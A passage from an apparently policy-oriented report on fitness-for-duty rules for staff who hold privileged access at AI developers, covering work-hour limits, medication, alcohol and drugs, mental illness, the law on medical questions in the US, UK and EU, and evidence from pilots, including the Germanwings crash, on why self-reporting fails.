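| Nuclear limit | Seven days of just under 13 hours | Six days of 15 hours, one day off |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in 24 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 26 hours in 48 | Within the limit | 4 hours over |
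| 72 hours in seven days | 18 hours over | 18 hours over |
| 10-hour break between shifts | Within the limit | 1 hour short |
| 34-hour break in nine days | No such break | 1 hour short |

An AI developer that copied only the 16-hour limit would permit both schedules. The first would also pass the 48-hour limit, so ruling it out depends on the weekly cap and the long break. An engineer on the second schedule gets a whole day off, but if she finishes work at midnight just before it and starts again at nine the morning after it, her break lasts only 33 hours.

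The nuclear rule also limits habitual long working weeks. Employers must either give a minimum number of days off or keep each worker to an average of 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. Under the averaging option, someone who works 72 hours in one week of a six-week period can average no more than about 50 in the other five.

During the first 60 days of an outage, when a reactor is shut down for work such as refuelling, nuclear employers can set aside the usual averages and days off for most of these workers. Operators must still have at least three days off in every 15, and the limits of 16, 26 and 72 hours still apply. An AI developer could treat a product launch or a large training run similarly, allowing less rest than usual but keeping the maximum hours fixed. To exceed the maximum, a nuclear employer needs an individual waiver. The eCFR requires a face-to-face assessment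 of the worker no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and a written record of the circumstances, the scope of the work and the period.

Nuclear work-hour limits let an employer ignore unscheduled work done off site, such as advice given by telephone from home, if it takes no more than about 30 minutes in total during a break. This exemption seems sensible for a plant where such calls are unusual, but it would suit AI developers badly. An on-call engineer might deal with three alarms between midnight and 5 a.m., spending eight minutes on each, and the employer could still record an uninterrupted ten-hour break. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* reports that sounds which break up sleep reduce alertness the next day even when total sleep stays the same. A developer that adopted the nuclear limits would do better to count interruptions as well as hours.

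An amendment to the section on 30 March 2026 kept the limits, but further changes may follow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would add an exception for "sequestration events" and end the annual reporting of fatigue data to the regulator. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the exception would apply when conditions outside the plant force staff to remain on site, and would let other fatigue controls replace the usual limits for up to 60 days. The comment period closed on 27 July, and searches found no final rule. During the pandemic, the Commission was similarly prepared to exempt plants from the hour limits if they managed fatigue by other means. A cluster that engineers can administer from home would rarely need such an exception.

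Most AI staff work under much looser rules. The EU's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, although member states may let individual workers agree to exceed this and may exempt senior managers. In the United States, federal law generally does not limit adults' daily working hours, according to Shouse Law. The main federal statute on working time deals with overtime pay, and many well-paid software engineers are exempt from its overtime rules. A 90-hour week, nearly double the EU limit, is legal for most American engineers.

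At least one American safety manual covers desk work. The US Army Corps of Engineers' manual, in a training copy from OSHAcademy, requires a fatigue management plan when sedentary work, including office work, exceeds 58 hours a week. It does not cap hours at that figure, which may make the rule easier for an AI developer to accept. The sleep experiments support having some weekly limit, because the damage accumulates, but they do not establish that 58 or 72 hours is the right one, so the exact figure is a matter of judgement.

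### Medication and untreated illness

A medication's effect on the person matters more than which drug it is. Sedating medicines, including sleeping tablets and older allergy medicines, slow reactions, and some still have an effect the next morning. Opioids can cause drowsiness and slow thinking, especially in the first days of treatment or after a dose increase. Many people largely adapt to a steady dose, so an engineer who has taken the same opioid dose for a year may be safer than one who has just started.

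Stimulants can restore the feeling of alertness faster than the ability to perform. In the driving simulator study, sleep-deprived people who drank coffee reported feeling less impaired while their driving continued to get worse. Coffee is only a mild stimulant, and stimulants prescribed for attention deficit disorder treat a condition rather than make up for lost sleep. Still, the finding is a reason not to let someone start a fifteenth hour at the console because coffee has made them feel alert.

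Starting or stopping any of these drugs, increasing the dose or missing one can temporarily alter alertness or mood. Stopping some sedatives or antidepressants abruptly can also cause withdrawal symptoms. Employers therefore have reason to pay attention to recent changes in how someone is functioning rather than collect a list of prescriptions, which the law may not allow them to demand.

Aviation offers a simple model for one-off doses. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots who have taken an impairing medicine to wait five times its half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of the drug, before flying. About 3% of the drug remains after five half-lives. For a medicine with a 12-hour half-life, the wait is 60 hours. The agency advises pilots who know only the dosing instructions to wait five times the longest dosing interval after the last dose, which is 30 hours for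 a medicine taken every four to six hours.

The five-half-life rule doesn't work for someone who takes a medicine every day, since five half-lives never pass, so that person needs an individual assessment. The rule also doesn't account for the illness itself, and someone who took a tablet for a bad migraine may still have the migraine after the drug has cleared. Pilots have good reason to be strict because they can't stop mid-flight, but a weight custodian can usually postpone a copying job until the next day or hand it to a colleague. For AI staff, the rule therefore makes more sense as a default for the most dangerous permissions than as a ban on coming to work.

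Illness can impair people even when they take no medication. *The nature and magnitude of cognitive impairment in narcolepsy*, a meta-analysis, pooled 60 comparisons between matched controls and people with the most-studied form of narcolepsy, which causes severe daytime sleepiness. On average, the patients did worse in attention, memory and executive function (planning and self-control). Other illnesses can have slight average effects. *The Effects of Type 2 Diabetes on Cognitive Performance*, a review of reviews, found mostly small or negligible differences in attention, although a meta-analysis of middle-aged patients found a medium one.

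These reviews compare patients with healthy people rather than treated patients with untreated ones, so they don't measure the effect of treatment. They do show why a rule based on medication alone can go wrong. Doctors often treat narcolepsy with stimulants or other drugs that promote wakefulness. If a company denied access to its training cluster to anyone taking such a drug, an engineer whose medication keeps her awake would lose access, while an engineer with undiagnosed narcolepsy who regularly falls asleep while monitoring would keep it. The first engineer would also have a reason to stop taking her medication.

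Treatment can also impair judgement. Insulin can lower a diabetic person's blood sugar enough to cause confusion, and this can happen within an hour to someone who was fine at the start of the shift. The remedy is usually a sugary drink and a short rest, which most security departments would not think of as managing a risk.

### Alcohol, cannabis and ketamine

Alcohol impairs people while it is in their blood, and sometimes for longer. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* describes an experiment in which young pilots drank in the evening until their blood alcohol concentration reached 0.10% to 0.12% at bedtime. More than 14 hours after drinking, they flew a simulator worse than they had after a placebo, even though they had no alcohol left in their blood and would have passed a breath test.

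Nuclear workers must abstain from alcohol for at least five hours before a scheduled tour of duty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* keeps that period. Five hours is enough for the body to clear a glass or two of wine, but it would not have helped the pilots. The experiment tested a heavy dose in a small and specialised group, so 14 hours is no better as a universal rule, but it shows that people can still be unfit for duty after the alcohol has left their bodies.

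Alcohol and lost sleep also worsen each other's effects. *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function* reports that a dose of alcohol made people who had spent five hours in bed for each of five nights as sleepy as double the dose made people who had spent eight. In a similar experiment, people who drank enough to reach half the legal limit then in force in most US states were significantly more impaired in a driving simulator if they had spent four hours in bed instead of eight. So one beer could affect an engineer who is short of sleep about as much as two would affect her when she is rested. Any company rule that limits drinks without accounting for sleep will be too lax for the most tired staff.

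The main difficulty with cannabis is telling present impairment from past use. The drug impairs attention, short-term memory and reaction time. When someone smokes it, the strongest effects usually pass within hours, but traces can remain in a regular user's urine for weeks. A positive urine test therefore shows that a person has used cannabis, but it is very weak evidence of whether they can safely restart a training run that day.

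Ketamine is harder to classify because it is both a recreational drug and a medicine. It can make people feel detached from their body and surroundings, which would make any sensitive task unsafe while the feeling lasts. Doctors use it as an anaesthetic, and use a related drug, esketamine, to treat severe depression. Patients who take esketamine must not drive until the following day, after a restful sleep. An employer could suspend privileged access for the same period. A patient's depression might well impair her concentration at work more than a treatment she takes on Friday afternoons.

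Past use still matters when it points to a problem that is likely to recur. Someone dependent on alcohol may be sober in the morning and unfit by the evening, or unwell from withdrawal. That is a reason to assess how they are doing now and what support they have. There is less reason to bar someone who took a drug at a party two years ago, since they are presumably as alert today as anyone else.

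### Mental illness and security clearances

Mental illness covers too many conditions for a general statement about its effect on judgement to be very useful. Depression often disturbs sleep and concentration. A person in a manic episode may feel excellent, sleep three hours a night and take risks she would normally reject. Between episodes, she still has the illness but may not be impaired.

A diagnosis is also a poor way to identify dangerous insiders, and would be even if it had some connection with harm. Suppose that 500 people have privileged access, 100 of them have a mental health condition, and one in 1,000 people without a condition deliberately causes harm in a given year. Suppose also, purely for the sake of argument, that having a condition doubles the risk. With these invented figures, the company should expect 0.2 incidents a year from the 100 people with a condition and 0.4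 from the other 400. If it removed all 100, it would prevent an average of one incident every five years, miss two-thirds of the total, and lose a fifth of its staff with privileged access. In any one year, 998 out of every 1,000 people removed on these grounds would have caused no deliberate harm.

The US government faces the same problem with security clearances. Its adjudicators follow Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which covers psychological conditions under Guideline I. Jones writes in *Security Clearance Psychological Evaluations*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared workers, that the guideline is about impairment of judgement, reliability or trustworthiness. Adjudicators may not draw a negative inference solely because someone has had mental health counselling.

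Adjudicators can raise a concern under the guideline without a diagnosis. Jones notes that two of its five disqualifying conditions require no clinician's opinion. Two of the five conditions that count in an applicant's favour depend on the applicant being in treatment. The guideline resembles a functional standard because adjudicators can worry about undiagnosed conduct and be reassured about a serious illness that is under control. It also gives them a good deal of discretion. Under a separate guideline, an applicant who refuses an official evaluation without reasonable cause normally loses the case.

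Official figures suggest that psychological conditions rarely lead to the denial or loss of a clearance. DCSA (2024), the Pentagon agency that handles clearances, counted 7,707,459 cases, which the Defense Department dates to 2013 to 2023. Of these, 142,336 involved a psychological condition. The agency denied or revoked 178 clearances on psychological grounds alone, or about one in 43,000 of all cases and one in 800 of those involving a psychological condition. Another 1,165 people lost or failed to get a clearance because of a psychological concern and at least one other concern.

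The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By The Numbers* (2024) quotes a press report that gives an even lower count of 68 such decisions since 2012, out of nearly 5.4 million cases. The two totals evidently cover different sets of cases, but the proportion is tiny in both. In the financial years 2019 to 2023, psychological conditions ranked only seventh or eighth among the grounds adjudicators cited, behind drugs, alcohol and money.

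DCSA states that nobody in its count lost a clearance solely for seeking care. The usual problem was that a person had ignored medical advice or avoided treatment they clearly needed. The agency has an interest in saying so, since it published the figures to persuade worried staff to see a doctor. The figures also leave out people who withdrew their applications or never applied because they expected to fail. They cover adjudicators' decisions, not whether those people later caused harm, so they cannot be used to determine how strongly mental illness and insider incidents are connected.

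SEAD 4 does not bind private AI developers, but they could easily adopt its provisions on treatment. If a developer kept the health questions in the SL5 draft's private clearance questionnaire but left out the guideline's protection for people who seek help, a weight custodian with insomnia and low mood would have good reason to put off seeing a doctor until after her next screening.

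## What employers may ask and what staff must disclose

An employer can usually ask a weight custodian whether she is fit to work tonight. Asking what illness she has or what medication she takes is legally much riskier, and in the United States the rules depend on when the employer asks. The main federal statute is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers private employers with 15 or more staff and whose rules on medical questions are in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination* section. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these rules and interprets them in its *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000). The guidance does not bind courts, but it is a good guide to which company policies the agency might challenge.

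### Before an offer, after it and on the job

Before offering someone a job, an employer may not ask whether they have a disability or how severe it is, even if the answer matters for the work. The employer may ask whether they can do particular parts of the job, such as answering alarms at night.

The employer has the most freedom to ask about health between making the offer and the new employee's first day. It may then ask almost any medical question, or require an examination, as long as it treats everyone entering the same job category alike. It must keep the answers in separate, confidential files. If it withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason was "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

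Once someone has started work, the medical questions themselves must meet that standard. According to the EEOC, the employer generally needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair the person's ability to do essential parts of the job or make them a "direct threat" to safety. The restriction protects every employee, so even a healthy engineer can object to a form that asks about her prescriptions.

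The restriction covers only questions that are likely to reveal a disability. The table applies the EEOC's distinctions to a weight custodian.

| Question | Before an offer | After an offer | On the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you do this task safely? | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Have you been drinking? | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Which prescription drugs do you take? | Not allowed | Allowed if everyone entering the job must answer | Only with evidence about this person, or in some public-safety jobs |
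| Have you ever had treatment for depression? | Not allowed | Allowed if everyone entering the job must answer | Only with evidence that makes the answer relevant |

A manager may ask an employee who looks tired whether she is feeling all right, or ask a bereaved employee how she is coping. He may also ask about current illegal drug use. Asking about ketamine can be awkward, because an engineer who answers honestly may reveal that a doctor is treating her for depression. The manager would do better to ask whether she can do the task.

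The EEOC gives several examples of what does and doesn't count as objective evidence. In one, a tax auditor completes a third fewer audits than her colleagues, makes numerous mistakes, and explains that her lupus medication makes it hard to concentrate. Her supervisor may ask whether the medication is new and how long the side effects should last. In another, an employee of a small computer consulting firm takes extended leave after her mother's death, and colleagues start a rumour that she is being treated for depression and has threatened people. Her manager may not question her about her health, because he sees her every day and has noticed no sign of this, and none of the colleagues he speaks to confirms the story.

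These rules would limit how a developer could use the SL5 draft's private clearance questionnaire. The developer could ask applicants the form's health questions only after making an offer, and repeating them at the draft's regular rescreenings would mean questioning current employees, who have more protection. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports that the EEOC objected to a public employer's annual fitness-for-duty form that asked about any overnight hospital stay in the past five years and any non-routine doctor's visit in the past twelve months. The draft's interviews with referees carry a similar risk, since the EEOC treats asking a colleague, relative or doctor about an employee's disability the same as asking the employee.

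An employer has another opportunity to ask medical questions when it promotes someone. An engineer who applies for a custodian's post in her own company counts as a new applicant, and her current manager may not tell the interviewer what he knows about her health. After making a conditional offer, the company may ask her the same medical questions it asks every other incoming custodian. If someone only covers the post temporarily, the rules for current employees still apply.

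### Direct threat and the weight custodian

An employer with evidence that a medical condition is impairing an engineer's work does not need to prove that she is dangerous before asking about the condition. The direct-threat test matters most when a company wants to ask all its custodians about medication without evidence about any of them.

Corada, a disability-compliance website, reprints the EEOC regulation that defines a direct threat. It means "a significant risk of substantial harm" to the health or safety of the person or others, which the employer cannot eliminate or reduce by reasonable accommodation. (An accommodation is a change to the job or workplace that lets a disabled person do the work.) The employer must assess the individual's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. Four factors count:

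- how long the risk will last
- the nature and severity of the potential harm
- how likely the harm is
- how imminent it is

Corada's *Standards Necessary for Health and Safety* gives the example of a teacher with tuberculosis who might be contagious for only two weeks once she has the right medication, so two weeks' absence would remove the threat. Its other example is a person with epilepsy who has recently lost consciousness during seizures, and who might endanger lives as a bus driver but not in a clerical job. For mental or emotional disabilities, the EEOC's commentary, in LSU Law's *The ADA and its administrative regulations* (1991), requires the employer to identify the specific behaviour that would pose the threat, so a diagnosis of bipolar disorder would not be enough. If a case reaches court, the employer has to prove the threat with objective evidence rather than speculation, according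 to the Ninth Circuit's *ADA Defenses Direct Threat*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts that cover California and neighbouring states.

Employers generally may not ask all their staff what medication they take. The EEOC challenged a South Dakota casino in court for making every employee report prescription and non-prescription drugs, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles. The EEOC makes a limited exception for positions affecting public safety. An employer may be able to require staff in these positions to report medication that could impair essential work, but it must show that impaired performance would create a direct threat. The EEOC gives armed police officers and airline pilots as examples, and says the exception does not cover a fire department's administrative staff.

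EEOC lawyers have interpreted the exception narrowly in two informal letters, neither of which is an official opinion. The EEOC (2008) concluded that bus drivers in a city whose buses carried more than 12 million passengers a year did not fit squarely within the exception. It reasoned that a bus accident does less harm than an airline accident, and that a bus driver's job, unlike a police officer's, does not exist mainly to protect the public from outside forces. The EEOC (2007) took a similar view of dive, aviation and maritime jobs at a federal agency.

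Both reasons for excluding bus drivers could support including weight custodians. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, the death toll might far exceed that of an air crash. A custodian's job also includes keeping thieves out, which makes her more like an armed guard than a driver. And nobody can recall a model once it has been copied outside the company.

The difficulty is that the harm would be indirect. An impaired custodian would have to approve the wrong request, a thief would have to take the copy, and someone would have to use it to hurt people. The test also covers only health and safety, so destroying an expensive training run would not count, and neither would an intrusion into another company's database unless it put people at risk. The regulation also does not prescribe simply multiplying probability by severity. A court could well dismiss a one-in-a-million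 chance of killing ten million people as speculation, even though its expected toll is the same as that of the certain death of ten.

In *Luck v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co* (Channell, 1990), a California appeal court upheld a jury award of $485,042 to Barbara Luck, a programmer whom a railway had fired for refusing an unannounced urine test. She wrote programs for the engineering department and had nothing to do with running trains. The railway argued that a programmer impaired by drugs might make a decision that eventually endangered the public. The court answered that safety could not justify testing an office worker whose mistake could injure someone only through a long chain of events. It contrasted her with an armed agent or train driver, who may have no chance to correct a mistake before someone gets hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug-Testing Defeat Allowed to Stand* reported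 that the US Supreme Court declined to review the award.

*Luck* only partly helps a custodian who objects to a medical question. Her permissions are more directly connected to the danger than Luck's were, and a mistaken approval could be impossible to undo. Two-person authorisation would weaken the employer's argument, however, because a second custodian could intervene. A developer would therefore have its strongest case for asking about medication when its access controls were weakest, but it would not want to rely on that weakness in court.

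The case also concerned drug testing and California's constitutional right to privacy, not the ADA. The state's supreme court set a new standard for privacy claims four years later, when it upheld drug testing of college athletes (Los Angeles Times' *Random Drug Testing of NCAA Athletes Upheld* (1994)). In 1999, an appeal court upheld random testing of employees in safety-sensitive work, according to the law firm Littler. Seyfarth, another law firm, explains in its *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) that random testing in California now requires either a federal mandate or a strong case that the staff concerned would pose an imminent threat with irremediable consequences. The theft of model weights might be irremediable, but it is harder to argue that the resulting injuries would be imminent.

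The ADA's wording also leaves it unclear whether a threat to people outside the workplace counts, and most victims of a stolen model would be outside it. The U.S. Code refers to a threat to "other individuals in the workplace", while the EEOC's regulation refers more broadly to "others". In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld the regulation's coverage of threats to the worker's own safety, which also goes beyond the statute's wording. But since 2024 federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

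It is unclear whether weight custodians fall within the public-safety exception. The argument for including them is serious, but it depends on a harm that has not yet happened and that would occur only if several people acted in certain ways after the custodian's mistake. A developer that required all its custodians to list their medication would take a considerable legal risk for information of doubtful value, since a drug's name does not show how well someone is working.

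### California's additional rules

Like the federal ADA, California's Fair Employment and Housing Act requires medical questions to employees to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also defines disability more broadly, because a condition need only limit a major life activity, such as working, while the ADA requires a substantial limitation.

Since January 2024, the state Act has also protected people who use cannabis off duty and away from work, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). Employers generally may not ask applicants about past cannabis use. The law does not give anyone a right to be impaired at work, and it exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or security clearance. Using its own version of the federal questionnaire would not qualify a developer for that exemption, so it would need to rewrite the drug questions for California.

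Another state law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, requires employers that receive medical information to keep it confidential. When an employer requests and pays for an examination, the doctor may tell it, without the employee's authorisation, what limits there are on her fitness for her present job, but not their medical cause. The doctor could write "no solo work on the cluster for two weeks" but not "recovering from a depressive episode". An employee may refuse to authorise the release of further records. The employer may not discriminate against her for refusing, but it may take any action that the lack of information makes necessary.

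Seyfarth notes that the state's general consumer privacy law has also covered employees' personal information since January 2023. A larger developer therefore has to account for fitness records as well as customer data.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly restricts health questions before a job offer. Employers may still ask questions necessary to establish whether the applicant can carry out a function intrinsic to the work. The Act also exempts vetting for reasons of national security. A private company that vets staff on its own initiative might struggle to rely on that exemption, even if it worries about foreign spies.

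The Act has no direct equivalent of the American business-necessity test for questions to current employees. An employer that removes someone's access because of the effects of a disability must generally show that the decision was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It must also make reasonable adjustments, the British term for accommodations. Addiction to alcohol or recreational drugs does not itself count as a disability, but an illness that results from it can.

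Data-protection law does more to limit what British employers collect. Under the UK GDPR, health information is "special category" data, so an employer needs a lawful basis for using it and must also meet an additional condition. One condition covers information the employer needs to meet its duties under employment law, including health and safety law. Another covers occupational medicine, if a professional with a duty of confidentiality handles the information. Consent is a poor basis because few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

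Article 9 of the EU's GDPR has much the same structure as the British version, which derives from it. Member states may add their own conditions for health data and rules for employment, so a developer with offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich may need three versions of its policy.

European courts interpret the term "health data" broadly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU Court of Justice applied it to a statement that a woman had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. A duty lead who asks an engineer how she is and writes nothing down is probably outside these rules, but if he types "off tonight, migraine" into the team's chat, he creates a health record that everyone in the channel can read.

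### What clearance holders must report

People with US security clearances must disclose much more. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), explains the reporting rules in force since June 2017. They apply to anyone, including contractors, who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive government position. People with Secret clearances must report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems, among other things. Those with Top Secret access must also report marriages, cohabitants and foreign bank accounts.

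Clearance holders must also report certain concerns about one another, including alcohol abuse, drug misuse, and apparent mental health issues where there is reason to believe they may affect someone's ability to protect classified information. The wording on mental health resembles a functional standard, since a diagnosis alone would not justify a report.

SEAD 3 would still be a poor model for detecting impairment. The ODNI's lists of what people must report about themselves do not include fatigue or ordinary medication, so a clearance holder can comply with every item and still be too tired to work safely. An engineer who starts treatment for alcoholism has to report it, but a colleague who drinks just as much and avoids doctors has no treatment to report.

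Developer employees who hold clearances for classified government work must follow SEAD 3, but ordinary staff have no duties under it. Employing cleared staff does not entitle a developer to ask everyone else the same questions. The ADA permits medical inquiries that another federal law requires, but the EEOC told the bus operator that federal drug-testing rules could not justify examinations more extensive than those rules required.

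### What a contract can add

For people without a clearance, an employment contract can impose many duties about conduct rather than health. It can cap working hours, require rest before a sensitive task, ban alcohol for a fixed period before an on-call shift, and require staff to stop work when unfit. It can also require staff to certify periodically that they can work safely. The EEOC advised that asking bus drivers to certify that they could do their jobs safely, with or without accommodation, would not be a disability-related question.

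The EEOC suggested in its letter that employers could encourage honesty by warning that a false certification might lead to discipline or dismissal. That seems fair for someone who knowingly lies, but it would be harsh on an engineer too sleep-deprived to notice that her work has got worse.

American courts generally do not let employees waive their future rights under discrimination law, so an employer cannot make a forbidden question lawful by having staff sign a consent form. Broad consent clauses can also fail because their scope is unclear. When Luck was hired, she signed a form allowing medical examinations as often as her employer thought necessary. According to Channell, the form did not make clear whether it still applied after the hiring process, and the jury evidently decided that she had not consented to the later test.

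Employers cannot avoid these rules by using contractors. In one EEOC example, a temporary agency pays a programmer while its client controls his daily work. He is an employee of both, and each needs a proper reason to ask him medical questions. A contract also cannot simply exclude everyone who takes a particular drug. The EEOC's *Use of Codeine, Oxycodone, and Other Opioids* (2024) tells employees that, unless another federal law disqualifies them, an employer must consider whether they could do the job safely and effectively before rejecting them for lawful opioid use.

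### A sample reporting rule

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties with a short rule about the task:

> Staff who are not fit to do a listed task safely must tell the duty lead before starting it. They do not have to say why. The duty lead will postpone the task or give it to someone else, and will not ask for a medical reason.

The listed tasks might include copying weights, restarting a training run and approving a test with safeguards off. The rule treats a sleepless night, a new prescription and a family crisis in the same way. Because it covers only ability to do the work, an American employer does not have to show that its custodians belong to a public-safety occupation. The rule also suits European data-protection law, which requires employers to collect no more personal data than they need. Adding "for example, because of medication" would undermine the rule by prompting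 staff to mention medication, which it is meant to avoid.

The duty lead will still sometimes learn the reason, as when an engineer volunteers that her antidepressant dose has changed. The EEOC treats voluntary disclosures as confidential medical information, though a federal appeals court took a narrower view of employers' duties in *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012). The simplest precaution is to tell the team only that someone else is taking the task. The company need record only the task, the time and the replacement's name, and should delete the record once it is no longer needed. In Europe, even those details might count as health data if they reveal a pattern of illness.

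A single report that an employee is unfit would rarely justify medical questions. Five reports in a month, together with unusual mistakes, might justify them if the evidence pointed to a medical cause, but the employer's questions should be about how that cause affects her work.

Repeated reports can also lead to a request for accommodation. Suppose an engineer with narcolepsy asks to stop watching the cluster overnight. If her need is not obvious, an American employer may ask for documents about the condition and the limits it causes, but usually not for her full medical records. It must then consider changes such as day shifts or a second person on watch. The ADA does not require a change that would cause the employer undue hardship, and it generally does not require removing an essential part of the job.

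The company also has to decide how to pay an employee who says she is unfit to work. If she loses an on-call bonus each time she says so, the rule penalises her for being honest, and if she keeps losing it because of a disability, she may have a discrimination claim.

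## Why self-reporting misses cases

A rule that lets staff hand over a task without giving a reason avoids most of the legal trouble, but it relies on the impaired person to raise the problem. She may not notice that she is impaired, or she may notice and say nothing because she fears the consequences of reporting. If she does report it and nothing happens, she has little reason to do so again.

Pilots are the best-studied case of self-reporting. They must stop flying when they are unfit, and between medical examinations they are largely responsible for reporting it themselves. Their reasons for staying silent probably apply to AI developers too, but the percentages below do not, because pilots can lose a licence and AI staff have none.

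### Unnoticed impairment and unanswered reports

People who are short of sleep are poor judges of their own performance. Mental illness can be worse, because it may damage the judgement needed to recognise it. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a narrative review, reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. The two views can't both be accurate for the group as a whole. Promises of pay or confidentiality won't lead someone to report a problem she doesn't believe she has, so somebody else has to notice it.

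At a company with few custodians, someone who reports being impaired may have to do the task anyway. Suppose an engineer tells the duty lead at 2 a.m. that she is too tired to restart a training run. Nobody else on the rota has the permissions, so the lead asks her to do it carefully and go to bed afterwards. She has followed the rule, but the risk is unchanged, and next time she will probably restart the run without reporting that she is tired. A developer could avoid this by naming a replacement for every sensitive task before the shift begins.

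### What pilots keep from their doctors

William Hoffman, a neurologist, and six other physicians surveyed 3,765 American pilots about avoiding healthcare. About 56% said they had done so in some way, for instance by flying with a new symptom they thought a doctor should see. According to Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*, 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information and 7% had not reported a prescription medicine. Hoffman and other researchers link this behaviour to fear of losing the medical certificate, which pilots need to fly.

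*Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from the large pilots' union ALPA, points out that the sample behind the 56% included military, corporate and general aviation pilots as well as airline pilots. The figure is therefore not an estimate for airline pilots alone. The researchers recruited through social media and US Air Force clinics, and pilots with a grievance against the medical system may have been more inclined to respond. The figure also counts pilots who avoided a doctor once, years ago, the same as those who do so habitually.

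The military pilots make little difference to the overall figure. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, which apparently draws on the same survey, found avoidance in 72% of 264 military pilots. If all 264 were among the 3,765, leaving them out would lower the overall figure only to about 55%. A calculation like this cannot correct for the pilots who never saw the advertisement or chose not to click on it.

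Anonymity seems to affect what pilots will admit. In *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*, Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016) surveyed airline pilots anonymously online about depression. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a systematic review, reports that 12.6% of these pilots, who came from more than 50 countries, had depression and 4.1% had suicidal thoughts. Estimates of depression across the reviewed studies ranged from 1.9% to 12.6%, and the review suggests that pilots may have reported less depression when they were not anonymous because they feared for their careers. The studies also differed in other ways, and a high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis, so the gap does not measure concealment precisely.

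*Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports on an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots. Of these, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and 12.5% felt alone with their distress.

The *Final Report* (2016) on the Germanwings crash, by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, cites older data on pilots with depression. Between 1992 and 1997, 1,200 pilots called an American medical advice service after a doctor had diagnosed depression and recommended antidepressants. About 60% said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, 15% said they would take it and keep flying without telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and 25% planned to take sick leave and return once they had clearance. These figures are stated intentions and cover only pilots who were worried enough to call for advice.

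The other source does not depend on what pilots say. Researchers identified 61 pilots who had died in US civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001 with a common type of antidepressant in their bodies. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the FAA, and three of those seven had reported taking the drug. Finding an antidepressant does not show that the drug or the depression caused the crash. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* addresses causation more directly. Using strict criteria, it estimates that unreported health problems played a part in at least 5% of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015.

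### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Several people knew he was unwell, but none of them could have grounded him.

He had been severely depressed in 2008 and 2009, during his training. Lufthansa's aeromedical centre at first refused to renew his medical certificate, then issued one with a waiver that would lapse if the depression returned. New symptoms appeared in December 2014, about five months after his last examination. Over the next three months he saw several doctors about his eyesight, sleep and anxiety. On 10 March 2015, one of them suspected psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital.

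| Who | What they knew | What they apparently did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The co-pilot | His symptoms, medication and sick notes, and the terms of his waiver | Possibly how ill he was |
| His own doctors | The symptoms they saw, the drugs they prescribed and the sick notes they wrote | That he was still going to work |
| The aeromedical examiners | His earlier depression and the waiver | Anything after July 2014 |
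| Germanwings | The sick leave he reported | The other sick notes, and that he had relapsed |

The airline recorded him as sick from 16 to 22 March and put him back on duty on the 23rd. It never received a medical certificate dated 12 March that signed him off work for 19 days, including the day of the crash. The certificate could have kept him from flying without revealing a diagnosis, but the airline would receive it only if he delivered it. An AI developer that asks for a doctor's opinion on an employee's fitness for work should therefore arrange, with the employee's agreement, for the doctor to send the conclusion directly to the developer.

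BEA offers three possible reasons for the co-pilot's silence. His illness may have made him lose touch with reality. He stood to lose his income, and he had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. He would also have lost a career he had wanted for years. Lufthansa said it already insured young pilots against medical grounding (Fortune, 2016), but the policy would have paid him a single sum of €58,799, and only if he became permanently unfit. That sum roughly matched the cost of his training and would not have replaced his salary. He had written in an email that the waiver was making it hard to buy more insurance.

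The co-pilot's doctors also had reasons not to report him. Under German law, a doctor who broke confidentiality could face up to a year in prison. The law allowed disclosure to avert an "imminent danger" but did not define the term, and doctors elsewhere told the investigators that they would report only an obvious threat. BEA thought the co-pilot's doctors probably assumed that he would stay at home, but this is a guess because none of them agreed to speak to the investigators.

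BEA recommended clear rules requiring doctors to tell the authorities when a patient's health is very likely to endanger the public. France's biggest pilots' union opposed the change on confidentiality grounds, while a German union thought the recommendations could make another such disaster less likely (Carrier Management (2016)). The surveys partly support the French union's objection, since pilots who already avoid doctors might avoid them more. The proposal would achieve little for AI staff at present, because a doctor who is worried about a weight custodian has no licensing authority to notify.

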